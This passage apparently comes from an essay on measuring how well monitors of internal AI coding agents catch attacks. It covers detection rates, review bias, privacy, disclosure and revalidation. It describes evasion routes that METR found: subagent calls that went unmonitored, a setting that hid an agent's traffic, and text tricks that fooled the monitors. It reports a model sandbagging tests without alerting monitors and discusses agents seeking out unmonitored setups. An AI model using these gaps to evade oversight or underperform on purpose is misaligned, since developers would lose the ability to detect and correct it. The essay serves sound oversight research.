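| Flagged by the monitor | 475 | 175 |
| Sent to human review | 460 | 100 |
| Escalated by reviewers | 450 | 60 |

The monitor flags 35% of the subtle attacks, but the developer would act on only 12%. Anthropic has acknowledged a gap of this kind in its own testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the company has not extensively evaluated the stages where AI summarises flagged records and people review them, and that it sometimes updates its filters without checking how many additional dangerous records they then discard.

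A developer that runs this test has to avoid sending reviewers too many test attacks at once. The 650 flagged attacks in the table would raise the share of dangerous sessions among the flags from 0.8% to about 7%, and people find targets more easily when targets are more common. Spreading the attacks over many months would keep that share closer to its normal level.

GovAI's fourth recommendation covers detection delay, which sensitivity does not measure. An offline monitor that flags every attack a week late has a sensitivity of 100% but prevents none of them. A study should measure the delay from the harmful action until someone who can stop the agent learns of it, because a flag can wait in a queue for a long time.

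Published figures are also hard to compare between companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went on to further review. For Anthropic, they calculate that people read at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. The first figure counts coding sessions escalated for review and the second counts records of all kinds that people read, so the gap of at least tenfold doesn't show that OpenAI reviews a larger share. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to set a minimum standard so that every company reports the same measures.

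OpenAI has published more since GovAI's assessment, including its results on recorded incidents. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three ways to find out whether a model behaves as intended: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It also covers the limits of each approach, including that models may recognise when they are being tested.

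In that account, the monitor is an instrument for measuring the model. So if confirmed catches fall after a new release, the model may be behaving better or the monitor may have become less sensitive. The developer needs new evidence about the monitor's sensitivity before reporting the fall as progress.

### Claims that outsiders can test

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, proposes starting from specific claims. In its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators who work inside a company try to verify or falsify the company's safety claims. monika_j and Hobbhahn applied this to monitoring in November 2026 and listed six claims. The first is that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses agents internally. The second is that they would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning agents running within the company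 but outside its control. The third is that the monitors themselves can be trusted, which is open to question when a company builds them from its own internal models.

These claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. One unmonitored agent refutes the first, and one missed attack refutes the second if it means that monitors would always detect a rogue deployment. Even many successes would leave some doubt about the second. If the monitors caught all 59 simulated rogue deployments in a test, evaluators could be 95% confident that their sensitivity to deployments of that kind was at least 95%, but a real one might be of another kind. A developer should therefore state its claim with a number, such as "the monitors detect at least 90% of attacks of these types", so that evaluators know what would count against it.

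METR's trial at Anthropic in March 2026 suggests that inside access is worth having. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitors. The employee found that the monitors missed every call an agent made to a subagent, a helper that the agent starts itself. Changing one setting on the computer also caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. Simple tricks in the text reliably fooled the monitors, even when their instructions warned about the attack. Measuring the catch rate on stored synthetic attacks would not have revealed the gaps in coverage, because testers hand those attacks straight to the monitor.

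OpenAI began a larger programme in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether monitors could detect reasoning about subverting oversight. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions it worked under and what limited it. Such a description serves the same purpose as the flow diagram in a STARD report, because readers need to know where the evaluators could look if they found no failures.

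### Cost and privacy

The most obvious objection to all this is the amount of reading. At half an hour each, the 15,139 sessions in the model report, including the planted ones, would take about 7,600 hours to read. Repeating the study every quarter would take about 15 people working full-time. That is a lot for a small company, but a company running 30,000 agents could almost certainly afford it.

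A developer willing to accept less precision could review a random 1,000 of the flagged sessions instead of all 10,079, saving about 4,500 hours. Reviewers would find about eight dangerous sessions, so the estimated number of catches would still be about 80, but with an interval from roughly 35 to 160. I would reduce the number of flagged sessions reviewed before reducing the number of unflagged ones, because the 5,000 unflagged sessions are the only source of information about misses in ordinary traffic.

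Random review also exposes harmless work to reviewers. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads entire conversations, but that people see only the ones that appear problematic. This protects employees' privacy but guarantees verification bias, which the developer can avoid only by giving up a little of that privacy. In the model report, reviewers read 5,000 of 989,921 unflagged sessions, so an employee's harmless session has about a 1 in 200 chance of being read.

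Developers can limit the harm further by having reviewers work in a secure room on company computers, as researchers do with sensitive health records. Removing names and passwords beforehand is also sensible, as long as it doesn't delete evidence. For example, an agent that copies a password to an outside server looks harmless if the password is missing from the record. Customers' conversations are more sensitive than employees' coding sessions, and a developer may have to ask customers for permission to use them. If so, the sample will contain only customers who agree, and the report should include the number who refused.

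### Could a detailed report help an agent escape detection?

Agents can search the internet, and developers train new models on text from it, so a published weakness may reach the systems that could exploit it. The risk depends on how much detail the study publishes. An agent that learns that a monitor catches 80% of attacks still doesn't know how to avoid being caught. A list of the attacks that the monitor missed would be far more useful to it.

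Coverage by type of deployment, GovAI's first recommendation, falls somewhere between the two. An agent could learn from a report that local setups are unmonitored and work there to avoid detection, but it may discover this without the report. METR called the setting that hid traffic from Anthropic's monitors "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure, but internal agents work in that infrastructure all day.

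Security researchers tell a company about a flaw privately and publish it once the company has had time to fix it. OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors also include disclosure periods. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that evaluators see everything they need in confidence and publish detailed reports. The developer could remove sensitive information from these reports but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. A public report could then give total coverage, error rates and intervals, while the missed attacks and exact gaps stayed confidential until the developer had fixed them.

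Developers also worry that an honest study may embarrass them or end up in court. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* says developers largely have to accept this risk, but it also mentions contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would make the published results misleading. If ten developers commissioned studies and the four with the worst results withdrew, readers would see six good reports and not know that the others existed. STARD's checklist includes a registration number for this reason. A developer could similarly announce each study before it starts, with its threshold and planned sample, so that readers could at least notice a missing result.

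### How long do the results last?

A validation study describes one monitor reading the sessions of one set of agents, and developers change both constantly, so its results can quickly go out of date. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, and better at controlling what the reasoning contains. When told to, it can also deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors built to detect this. In METR's tests, letting monitors read an agent's reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80%. If a new agent's reasoning stopped being informative, a monitor that depended on it could lose much of that gain even if the monitor itself hadn't changed.

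*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Developers don't have to repeat the whole study each time, because different changes invalidate different parts of it.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New agent model | Synthetic attacks that the new agent carries out, and a fresh random sample of its sessions |
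| New monitor or new instructions | The monitor's verdicts on all stored sessions and attacks, and human review of a sample of its new flags |
| New threshold only | The calculations, using stored scores, and review of sessions that have changed sides |
| New filter between monitor and reviewers | The passage of flagged attacks through the filter |

A developer can save work by testing a new monitor on stored sessions, but it must keep their sampling weights. In the model report, reviewers labelled 81 real sessions dangerous, and the old monitor had flagged 80 of them. Suppose a new monitor catches 72 of those 80, plus all 20 of the sessions the old one missed, including the one that reviewers found. Its true sensitivity is 92%, compared with 80% for the old monitor. Without weights, the old monitor scores 99% on the 81 labelled sessions and the new one scores 90%, so the developer would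 keep the worse monitor. If the missed session is counted at its weight of 13.4, the old monitor scores 86% and the new one 91%. This ranking is correct but depends on a single missed session, so the developer should also have people review what the new monitor flags before replacing the old one.
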